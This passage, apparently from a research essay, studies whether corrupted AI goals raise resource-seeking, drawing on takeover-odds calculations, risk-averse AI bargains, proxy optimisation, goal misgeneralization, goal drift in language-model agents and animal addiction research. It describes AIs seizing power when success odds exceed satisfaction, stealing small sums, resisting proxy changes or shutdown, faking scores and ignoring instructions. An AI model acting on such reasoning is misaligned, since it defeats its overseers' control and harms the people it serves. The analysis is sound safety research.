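This can happen even if Alex's wants never grow. If it gets 30 percent of what it wants, a takeover becomes attractive once its chance of success rises above 0.3, and training keeps making it more capable. Satiation would raise that threshold to 0.89 in the earlier example, which might postpone a takeover for a long time but would not rule one out, because a sufficiently powerful AI could pass any threshold below 1. Even an AI that people currently satisfy may find force more reliable than their continued goodwill, just as the patient agent in the hazard calculation had reason to guard a reward it already had. The story therefore illustrates a positive Δ for resources for protection, since an intact Alex that only wanted to help its developers would have no reward to defend against them.

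An agent with easily satisfied goals may also seek resources for someone else. In the later essay on risk, Mallen points out that a person or another AI seeking power could promise such an agent reward in return for help. If the warehouse robot wants only a full score, a thief who can provide one might persuade it to hand over the keys. The robot would then acquire access it has no use for, so its own modest needs would be a poor guide to how much it takes.

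### Caution about gambles

A coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth $50 on average, but many people would rather have $40 for certain. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to make the same choice, so that each extra unit of money or computing power is worth less to them than the last. They recommend the function

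u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly the value of extra wealth falls. With α at 0.01, $40 is worth 0.33 and the coin toss 0.32, so the AI takes the $40. No amount of wealth is worth more than 1, and $1,000 is already worth more than 0.9999. The whole universe is hardly better.

Suppose such an AI starts with nothing and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, and failure would leave it with nothing. Its developers offer to pay it to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 percent chance they will pay. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an offer of $394 is enough for it to cooperate. If the payment is spread over time and the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would want more than 98 percent of the universe at the same odds.

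The bargain still depends on trust. If the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the developers are to pay, no payment is large enough to deter it. Caution also gives the AI no reason to turn down resources it can get safely. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such an AI prefers more resources to fewer, and warn that too much caution can encourage petty theft. In their example, an AI can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal for a 99 percent chance of $10. With α at 0.01, cooperation is worth 0.50 and theft 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With α at 1, cooperation is worth 0.51 and theft 0.99, so it steals. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the appeal of large gambles more than the appeal of small, safe gains.

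A cautious agent might also want power as insurance. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that faces a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe, which a successful takeover would prevent. If the AI rebels, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 percent. If it cooperates, the chance stays at 20 percent, but it could use its payment to soften the damage in just over half of those cases, leaving a 9.8 percent chance of a catastrophe it can't soften. The AI still cooperates, but by a narrow margin and only if money remains useful to it during a catastrophe.

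### Whether diminishing returns survive corruption

An AI's caution about resources depends partly on what it wants them for. Suppose each dollar buys one paperclip and an AI values every paperclip equally. If it is rational and knows the price, it will value every dollar equally too. Training that makes it cautious about dollars must therefore change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. Thornley and MacAskill think the goal is the most likely to change, because false beliefs or irrationality would hurt the AI's performance in later training. If training then produced the wrong goal, that goal would at least have diminishing returns. For example, the AI might want paperclips but value each extra one less than the one before.

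This argument applies to objectives that go wrong while training is also rewarding caution. It doesn't apply if someone replaces the goal afterwards, because the new goal can have a different utility curve. The table shows the smallest payment that would secure cooperation after different corruptions, again assuming a 50 percent chance that rebellion succeeds and a 51 percent chance that the payment is made.

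| What the corruption does to the AI's caution | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| Leaves α at 0.01 | About $394 |
| Reduces α to 0.000001 | About $3.94 million |
| Removes diminishing returns | More than 98 percent of the universe |

An AI with the middle curve is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small. For example, it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. We would therefore learn little from its choices on small bets about how much it would risk for a fortune.

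Drift is less of a worry if it comes from the AI's own reasoning. Some cautious agents refuse a single favourable bet but would accept a long series of them, which gives them a reason to abandon their caution. Thornley and MacAskill point out that their recommended function avoids this problem, because an agent with it that refuses each of several independent bets will also refuse the whole series. The agent also doesn't become more willing to gamble as it grows richer. But real AIs could only approximate the function, so their caution may be less stable.

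Experiments so far show that training can make models more cautious, but not whether the models would stay cautious if their goals were corrupted. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned in small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously at low stakes. Thornley, who worked on the study, and MacAskill report that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. The experiment changed the size of the stakes but not the model's goal.

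In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a cautious character and trained four models to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. The two Gemma models, from Google, nearly matched copies that could read the description, while the two Qwen models, from Alibaba, improved much less. The larger Gemma model became too cautious when the choices were finely balanced.

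In questionnaires after the training, all four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. Their stated inclination to seek power changed only modestly, and their stated inclination to seek wealth barely changed. A model can thus become more cautious about gambles without expressing less interest in wealth. None of these models had a deliberately corrupted objective, so the study compares ordinary models before and after caution training and doesn't measure Δ.

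Thornley and MacAskill say that researchers should test whether training an AI to cheat on its tasks makes it less cautious. They see no contradiction in principle between cheating and caution, but training on one fault can have surprising effects elsewhere. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 language models, found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. If some of a model's caution comes from its ethical training, corruption that undid that training might also make the model more willing to gamble for resources, though the study did not test this.

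## What happens when a proxy or a means replaces the goal?

Corruption can change what resources an agent needs without changing its patience or caution. An agent that pursues a measurable proxy for its goal may need fewer resources, because the proxy omits work that required them or because the agent can fake a good score. It may instead need more, because the proxy omits the harm done by taking resources or because a resource such as money has become the goal. In experiments, game-playing agents have collected keys they had no use for, and language models have kept profitable investments after their instructions required them to sell. But the language models mostly continued what they had been doing, and when researchers reversed the order of the aims, this habit led agents to make less money.

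### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

A good proxy rises and falls with the goal under ordinary conditions, but pursuing it hard changes those conditions. Suppose the warehouse owner cares equally about deliveries and tidy aisles, but no sensor measures tidiness, so the robot's objective counts only deliveries. The robot has 100 units of charge a day. A delivery score of x takes x² units, because the nearest parcels are easy to reach and the rest are farther away. A tidiness score of y takes y² units for a similar reason. The robot at first spends most of its charge on tidying, then gradually shifts it to deliveries.

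| Delivery score (the proxy) | Tidiness score | Charge for deliveries | Charge for tidying | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 8 | 92 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 36 | 64 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 92 | 8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first, the proxy and the owner's value rise together. The owner's value peaks at about 14.1, when both scores are about 7.1, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. At the start, one more unit of charge adds about 0.18 points if used for deliveries and 0.05 if used for tidying, so the proxy favours the right change. By the fourth row these figures are reversed, but the robot's objective still favours deliveries. An owner who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

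This is a small case of the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In that model, a person values several attributes of the world, a constraint limits which combinations are possible, and the agent's proxy omits at least one attribute. The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, the total value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens if the proxy contains any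 other pair of attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If the robot stopped while the aisles were still somewhat tidy, it could let them get slightly worse and use the charge it saved for another delivery, so it would not yet have maximized the proxy.

The owner's loss in the table is limited because tidiness can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any extreme change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute, by any method, eventually reduces value for the person below any level we choose.

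These theorems don't show that the agent gathers more resources. The budget is fixed, so an intact robot and a corrupted one both use 100 units, and Δ is zero for the total. The intact robot would divide its charge equally between the two jobs, while the corrupted one ends up using all of it on deliveries. As in the model of the warehouse and the workshop, corruption can do people a great deal of harm without increasing the agent's total consumption.

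One remedy in the paper is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Another is for a person to keep replacing the proxy with the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. It also requires the agent to let the person change the proxy. An agent that judges the future by its present proxy would have a reason to prevent that change, and therefore to seek resources to protect the proxy. The model leaves out this incentive.

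### When the proxy needs more, and when it needs less

To see how a proxy affects the amount an agent gathers, we can extend the example by letting the robot draw any amount of charge. Suppose each unit subtracts 0.05 points by the owner's measure, half for wear on the equipment and half for delays to other machines waiting for a charger. If the robot's objective subtracts c points per unit, it does best by scoring 1/(2c) on each job that its objective counts, which takes 1/(4c²) units.

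| What the robot's objective includes | Cost per unit (c) | Charge drawn | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, tidiness, wear and inconvenience | 0.05 | 200 | (intact) |
| Deliveries, wear and inconvenience | 0.05 | 100 | −100 |
| Deliveries and wear | 0.025 | 400 | +200 |

A proxy that leaves out tidying halves the robot's demand for charge, because the robot no longer needs charge to tidy. If the proxy also leaves out the inconvenience to other machines, the robot demands twice as much charge as the intact robot does. An incomplete objective therefore reduces resource-seeking when the missing parts were mainly uses for resources, and increases it when they were mainly reasons not to take them.

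Faking can reduce demand much further. Suppose the owner wants 200 parcels delivered, and each takes 3 units of charge. The intact robot uses 600 units. A robot whose only objective is 200 scans can pass one parcel under the scanner repeatedly at 0.1 units per scan, so it uses 20 units and Δ is −580.

This saving depends on the fixed target. Since a scan now takes a thirtieth of the charge, each unit of charge yields 30 times as many scans and can be worth more to a robot that always wants more of them. Suppose the robot values its scans by the square root of their number, and each unit of charge it draws subtracts the same amount from that value. Then it draws 30 times as much charge as it would if it had to deliver every parcel. If the value instead grows with the logarithm of the number of scans, it draws the same amount. An easily faked proxy therefore leads an agent to seek fewer resources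 only if extra points soon stop mattering to it.

### When the means becomes the goal

Resources are natural stand-ins for a goal because having them usually goes with success. In *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill used money as an example. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", since it is worth only what it will buy. But people come to associate it with those things and then want it for itself, and the desire to possess it can become stronger than the desire to use it. Mill held that money had become part of these people's happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore objected that this contradicts Mill's claim that pleasure is the only thing people desire. They disagreed about the nature of happiness, but on either view a person who wants money for itself keeps accumulating it.

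Mill's distinction between possessing and using also applies to the robot. If it came to want charge for its own sake, it would fill every battery it could find and stop delivering parcels, since deliveries use charge. Δ would then be positive if a study measured the robot's holdings and negative if it measured consumption. But a robot that wanted only its own battery to be full would need just one charger.

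Even a slight tendency to value the means can displace the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* demonstrates this with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state that earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching the means, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move on to the goal, collect a large reward and return to waiting.

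Suppose the chance of leaving is 1 percent and the goal is worth 20 points. An agent that always moves on to the goal earns about 0.19 points per step on average. Suppose a faulty reward function then gives the agent 1 point per step at the means, a twentieth of what it gives for the goal. Under the faulty function, staying at the means earns 1 point per step, while moving on earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays there permanently and loses 1 point per step under the original reward function, the worst possible result.

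Training on people's choices can produce this kind of reward function. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. The paper proves that a standard learning method makes this mistake when people compare single steps and choose according to the future they expect. The method then learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself.

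In two of the paper's hypothetical examples, a corrupted objective makes the agent need more resources. In the first, an AI therapist is meant to cure patients of compulsions by having them resist for longer and longer periods. If its learned reward gives credit for each short period of resistance, it gets more reward by keeping patients at that stage indefinitely, which takes more sessions than curing them. In the second, people want an agent to shut itself down, but its reward function treats the steps towards shutdown as goals in themselves, so the agent stays on to repeat them. An intact agent would have shut down, so Δ is positive for continued operation.

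Such an agent may still need very little. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from people. The agent climbed the ladder that leads towards a key and stayed on the top rung, and all it needed was for the game to continue.

### Keys and coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stayed competent in new surroundings but pursued the wrong goal. They trained agents to play simple video games from screen images, typically for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, and then changed the levels.

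One game is a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and is the only way to earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

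*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the game, in which some levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and others have 10 keys and 3 chests. If everything is reachable, then in levels with 3 keys, an agent that pursues chests and one that pursues keys both have reason to collect all 3, so Δ is zero. In levels with 10 keys, the agent that pursues chests needs only 3, while the one that pursues keys takes all 10, so Δ is +7. Both goals are compatible with the training, and the difference appears only when keys are plentiful.

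These calculations are for ideal agents. Langosco and colleagues didn't report results on the same test levels for an agent that had learned to want chests. Their agent earned much less reward in the test than in training, but the two sets of mazes offered different opportunities to earn it. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can come to collect more of a means than it can use, but doesn't measure how many extra keys the corruption caused it to take.

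Their CoinRun experiments provide a better comparison. In this game, the agent avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They also let the agent walk through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

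Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin by practising on the altered levels without any reward there.

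The agents trained on varied levels serve as intact agents, since they learned the same game from nearly the same experience but kept the intended goal. But the end of a level isn't a resource, so comparing the two groups provides no information about Δ. In both games, training failed to separate the goal from something that accompanied it. This led to hoarding only in the maze, where the agents had learned to pursue a useful tool.

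Even an agent with an intact goal may be somewhat drawn to a tool it doesn't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square on a grid. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 percent of runs, although an indifferent agent would take that route about half the time. It reached the goal in 71 percent of these runs, compared with 76 percent on the same grid without the key. Nobody had corrupted this model's goal, so some of the key-collecting in other experiments might also occur without corruption.

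### Language models told to make money first

Language models receive most of their goals as written instructions, so researchers can test whether a model keeps pursuing a temporary goal after it has served its purpose. *Technical Report* looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts a means such as money or power as a permanent objective. Each agent managed a simulated fund whose goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It first had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, which would give it access to large environmental investments. Then it had to put all new money into low-emission companies and sell the high-emission ones.

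The researchers set in advance how long the fund would take to reach $5 billion, varying this from 2 to 64 quarters. They made sure that at least 95 percent of the fund was in profitable, high-emission stocks by then, and watched the agent for 10 more quarters. As a baseline, they ran the same model with cutting emissions as its only goal from the start. If the baseline agent put 80 percent of its available money into low-emission stocks and the agent that had first pursued profit put in 60 percent, the drift score was 0.2. A separate score compared the high-emission stocks that each agent still held at the end.

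Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, but how much it grew varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested new money wrongly in 240 runs, and at most failed to sell a few of its old stocks. The other models also tended to fail more by keeping old investments than by making new ones. When messages from investors also urged the agents to put returns first, in most runs GPT-4o mini described its goal as partly or wholly about profit.

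This kind of drift brings in more money. In one example from the simulation, analysts predict growth of 9 percent per quarter for a high-emission stock and 1.67 percent for a low-emission one. After four quarters, $100 would grow to about $141 in the first and $107 in the second. The baseline agent is a close but inexact stand-in for an intact agent, because it started with no investments while the other agent had a large portfolio to sell. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from unfinished selling rather than a new desire for profit.

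Further tests suggest that the agents were repeating their earlier behavior more than they were coming to value money. When the researchers erased the record of the profit phase but left the agent its investments, drift no longer grew with the length of that phase. Replacing the record with a long stretch of meaningless text caused little drift. But when the researchers kept the messages the agent had received and replaced its replies with random strings, the models became less able to do their job afterwards, apparently because they copied the pattern. Many of these differences weren't statistically significant, so the evidence for copying is only suggestive.

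Messages could also push the agents away from profit. In runs without a temporary aim and with plainly worded instructions, agents told to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when messages stressed environmental harm, while agents told to minimise emissions drifted by only 0.25 to 0.37 when messages stressed returns. The two sets of messages may not have been equally persuasive, but these results don't suggest a general pull towards profit.

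*Inherited Goal Drift* used the same simulation in 2026 to test models released in 2025, but reversed the aims, so agents first had to minimise emissions and then switch to maximising profit. Most of the newer models switched with little drift, except Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also had models take over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after it should have switched. When the first phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently switched fully to pursuing profit within the next ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones, so this drift would make the fund poorer. The study scored agents against perfect obedience instead of a baseline run, so it measures the difference from an intact agent less directly.

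In another test, agents again began by pursuing profit, but this time it was their only goal. After 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the original instruction to call for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned at length before acting. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet kept maximising profit, possibly because they didn't notice the new instruction. Across these experiments, an agent's past activity predicts its drift better than the usefulness of money does. An agent that has long been making money is likely to keep more of it than an intact agent would, and one that has long been doing something else is likely to make less.

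The values a model learned in training matter too. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a series of 12 programming tasks and a standing instruction. They compared runs where comments in the code argued against the instruction with baseline runs that had no such comments. GPT-5 mini, told to pass on users' records with personal details included, obeyed in the baseline runs but almost always disobeyed when comments argued for privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and passed on personal details it had been told to remove. Drifting in either direction gained the agents no money, access or computing power.

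## Why would a captured reward system raise demand for resources?

Drugs and electrical stimulation can act directly on brain circuits that normally respond to things such as food and company, which makes addiction the best-studied case of a captured reward system in a living agent. Its effect on the demand for resources depends largely on how much effort the reward takes. A rat that can stimulate its own brain by pressing a lever may stop eating, while a rat that has to work for a drug may work much harder when each dose takes more effort to get. In several experiments, though, most rats preferred sweet water or company to cocaine or heroin.

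### A lever wired to the brain

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals switch on a weak current by pressing a lever. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, but almost stopped whenever the researchers turned the current off. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to eat, with one lever for food and another for stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area mostly pressed for food.

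In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a similar case in a person, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she asked her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

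In these cases, stimulation required almost nothing but time. The hypothalamic rats gathered less food than they would have without the second lever, so Δ for food was negative. They didn't even protect their future stimulation, which would end when they died. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which foresees threats to its survival, would have eaten. The patient did seek more of one resource, control over the stimulator, but she didn't need money to get it.

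### When each dose has a price

Most drug users have to pay for their reward. Economists describe their response to price using a demand curve, which shows how much of a good an agent consumes at each price. Elasticity is the percentage change in consumption for each 1 percent rise in price. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, doubling the price multiplies consumption by 2^ε and total spending by 2^(1+ε).

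Suppose someone buys 10 doses a week at $10 each, and the price doubles.

| Elasticity | Doses after the rise | Weekly spending after the rise | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 8.1 | $162 | +62% |
| −1.5 | 3.5 | $71 | −29% |

The first buyer consumes less but needs more money than before. Economists call such demand inelastic, meaning its elasticity is between 0 and −1. If a captured reward system makes an agent's demand inelastic, the agent therefore has a reason to seek more income whenever its reward becomes more expensive.

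In animal experiments, the price is usually the number of lever presses per reward. Kearns (2025), in *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice*, describes a widely used equation by Hursh and Silberberg:

log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1).

Q is the amount consumed at price C, Q₀ is the amount the animal would consume if the reward were free, and k sets the range over which consumption can fall. α determines how quickly consumption falls as the price rises. A larger α means more elastic demand and a weaker reward (*The relative reinforcing efficacy of nicotine in an adolescent rat model*).

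Demand on this curve is inelastic when each reward requires few presses and becomes elastic as the requirement rises. The animal's total work peaks in between. With k at 2 and logarithms to base 10, the equation implies a peak of about 0.091/α presses. If α is 0.001, the animal makes at most about 91 presses, and if capture halves α, the maximum doubles to about 182. Raising Q₀ alone makes the animal take more when each reward requires few presses, but doesn't change the maximum number of presses it will make.

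Researchers can trace a whole demand curve in one session. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes a 110-minute procedure in which the dose per reward shrinks every 10 minutes, so the animal must press more times for each milligram. The last dose is about a three-hundredth of the first.

The curves show that animals can also do more total work for ordinary rewards when each one requires more effort. Kearns reports an experiment in which rats took about 50 rewards of saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, when each required one press. When each required 32 presses, they took only 6, but their total presses rose from about 50 to about 200. When heroin was also available for one press, the same increase in the saccharin requirement raised heroin's share of their choices from about 30 to 70 percent. Yet saccharin's share of their presses also rose, from about 70 to more than 90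 percent. Whether the rats seem to want saccharin more or less therefore depends on whether a study measures effort or choices.

Rising effort alone is therefore not a sign of capture. The relevant comparison is between an agent's demand before and after capture. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, made part of that comparison by giving 11 rats access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. The rats' daily intake rose from 7.3 to 26.0 milligrams. They had come to want more of the drug at the effort each dose required, but we can't tell from this whether α had fallen, and so how much harder they would have worked for it.

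### Effects on the demand for other things

A drug can also change how much of something else an animal wants. Kearns describes an experiment by Beasley and colleagues in which rats had a fixed number of presses, for instance 360, to divide between a drug and another reward. Each reward initially took 12 presses. The researchers then lowered the number of presses required for one and raised it for the other, and adjusted the total so that the change left the rats neither better nor worse off overall.

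One of the other rewards was a period of safety from electric shocks. Rats that could also work for cocaine kept taking the two in nearly the same proportions, even when the relative effort they required changed fourfold. Economists call such goods complements, like pasta and pasta sauce. Rats that could work for heroin instead switched towards whichever reward took less effort, so heroin partly substituted for safety. Kearns suggests heroin may have calmed the rats as a break from the shocks did.

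Captured reward can therefore raise or lower demand for another resource. An animal with ample cocaine may work harder for safety if cocaine makes it value safety more, but an animal with heroin may work less for safety if the heroin already provides what it wanted from safety. Among other pairs, heroin and saccharin were complements, cocaine and social contact were substitutes, and cocaine and saccharin had little effect on each other.

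An agent with few resources doesn't always put the captured reward first. In an experiment that Kearns reviews, baboons could choose between food and heroin throughout the day. When a choice came every 2 minutes, they chose each about 80 times. When the researchers lengthened the interval to 12 minutes, which gave them fewer choices, the baboons took much less heroin but almost as much food, treating heroin as a luxury. This finding doesn't support the simple idea that an addicted animal gives up everything else to keep its drug.

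An animal's response to scarcity also depends on what it can get elsewhere. Gunawan and colleagues also cut rats' choices between heroin and saccharin, from 540 to 18 per session. The share of available choices that the rats used for saccharin rose from about 30 to 70 percent. But when another group could easily get saccharin after each session, the same cut raised heroin's share from about 4 to 40 percent. Meeting an agent's ordinary needs may thus free its remaining resources for the captured reward.

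Supplying the drug had a less predictable effect. Rats that had three hours of easy access to heroin or cocaine after a session didn't choose the drug any less during the session. Monkeys behaved similarly even with 21 hours of extra cocaine access. People in laboratory studies, by contrast, chose less of the opioid hydromorphone when researchers told them they could have it free later. Kearns suggests that animals may respond to their present state rather than to what they'll get afterwards, as a cold rat would keep working for warmth even if warmth were coming. Similarly, Mallen's proposal to satisfy an AI's easily met wants works only if the AI takes into account what it has been promised.

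### Rats that turn down drugs

Cocaine may not be the strongest reward available. Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose eight times a day between an injection of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to saccharin-sweetened water. The rats sampled both before choosing, so they knew what each lever did. Ninety-four percent of them preferred the saccharin.

The researchers tried several ways to reverse the preference. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and they raised the number of presses required from two to eight. The rats still preferred saccharin, and their preference grew stronger when more presses were required. The preference also persisted in rats that had just taken cocaine, and in all 11 rats whose cocaine intake had escalated over three weeks.

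The work required does affect choice if it rises for only one of the rewards. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* made rats work up to 16 times as hard for saccharin as for cocaine, to find the point at which they chose the two equally often. Most rats valued saccharin more than cocaine, but chose it less often when it took enough extra work.

Rats may also choose company over drugs. Kearns discusses experiments by Venniro and colleagues, from 2018 onwards, in which rats gave up heroin when they could choose time with another rat instead. But these rats might have only about 15 choices in a session, so every dose of heroin meant noticeably less company. With more choices, they might have taken both. In another experiment, rats chose alcohol over company about 80 percent of the time when each took one press.

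Some of these choices may be habits, so choices alone don't prove that an animal still wants what it chooses. Vandaele and colleagues taught rats to choose between cocaine and saccharin, then made the saccharin worthless, either by letting the rats drink their fill or by pairing it with a substance that made them ill. The rats kept choosing it. In a related experiment, rats kept choosing water that they often didn't drink.

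The saccharin experiments are also a poor way to compare a captured reward system with an intact one. Sweetness normally signals energy, but saccharin has no calories, so it is itself a proxy. Rats preferred sugar to cocaine too, so the missing calories don't explain their preference for saccharin. Lenoir and colleagues speculate that rats are naturally oversensitive to intense sweetness because their ancestors lived where sugar was scarce. If so, the rats were choosing between two unusually strong rewards.

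### How past use raises present demand

Animal experiments show that use can escalate. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, offer an explanation in which people plan their whole lives consistently and never change their underlying preferences. At each moment, a person's utility depends on their consumption of the addictive good, c, their consumption of everything else, and a stock S that represents the lasting effects of past use. Leaving aside deliberate efforts to change it, the stock changes at the rate

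c − δS,

where δ is the fraction that wears off per unit of time. Someone who always smokes 10 cigarettes a day with δ at 0.1 per day ends up with a stock of 100. If they smoke more, the stock grows.

For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers the person's wellbeing and may lower their earnings. It can also make the next dose more valuable. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more today leads that person to consume more later. In their simplest version of the model, this happens when

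(σ + 2δ) × a > b.

Here σ measures the person's impatience, a is how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of another dose, and b is how quickly further additions to the stock become more harmful. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5 and δ is 0.2 per year. With σ at 0.05, the left side is 0.45 and the person isn't potentially addicted. Raising σ to 0.2 increases the left side to 0.60, which makes the person potentially addicted.

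If the effect of past use is strong enough, the stock has a tipping point. Above it, consumption keeps climbing, perhaps to a high stable level, and below it, consumption falls to zero. A temporary shock can push someone across. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who starts taking drugs under the stress of war and comes home with a stock large enough to sustain the habit, although most addicted Vietnam veterans did stop. The same mechanism explains why strong addictions end abruptly, because a dose today is worth less once a person plans to consume little later.

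The theory also predicts that people respond more to a price rise in the long run than at first, because their stock takes time to shrink. Becker and Murphy report a long-run elasticity of about −0.6 for cigarettes. If that elasticity held over a large price change, doubling the price would cut smoking by about a third and still raise spending on cigarettes by about 32 percent.

People in the model can't choose to work longer hours to pay for more drugs. Their earnings depend only on the stock, and a harmful stock lowers them. If they spend more on drugs, they must therefore spend less on other things at some point in life. An addicted person may thus have less money than before while wanting it more.

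The model also may not describe a corrupted objective, because the person's utility function stays the same after they become addicted and only the stock changes. An addicted person and an unaddicted one can have the same goal in different circumstances, just as a thirsty person and one who isn't thirsty can. Any rise in demand would then fall outside Δ, which compares different objectives.

### Whether people plan their addictions

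Many economists doubt that addicted people follow such plans. In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), Rogeberg calls the theory "empirically unfalsifiable" and says it rests on wildly inaccurate assumptions. In a message Gelman (2009) published on a blog, Rogeberg objects that, under the theory, people take heroin at increasing rates because they have worked out that this is the best plan for their lives.

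The usual statistical test of the theory can give false positives. It checks whether people's consumption today is correlated with their past and future consumption. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to ordinary groceries and found that milk, eggs and oranges also looked rationally addictive. In their simulations, the test easily gave this result when consumption just changed slowly from one period to the next. Economists have since found a simpler equation under which cigarettes fit the theory and milk doesn't, so the false positives may come from the test rather than the theory.

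There is better evidence that smokers look ahead to some extent. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds the earlier tests fragile and uses a different one, based on cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. Smoking fell after the tax rise became public but before the price changed. People who ignored the future would have had no reason to cut down early. But the result doesn't show that smokers follow a consistent lifelong plan, since someone who looks ahead but often gives in to temptation could also cut down early.

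Escalating use matters more for resource-seeking than whether people plan the escalation. If past use raises the value of the next dose, an agent with a captured reward system may need a growing income to pay for doses, even if it didn't foresee this.

### Money now or money later

Addicted people may also value the future differently. Psychologists often describe the value of a delayed reward with a hyperbola,

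V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the discount rate. This k has nothing to do with the constant in the demand equation. A person with a higher k gives up more money to avoid waiting.

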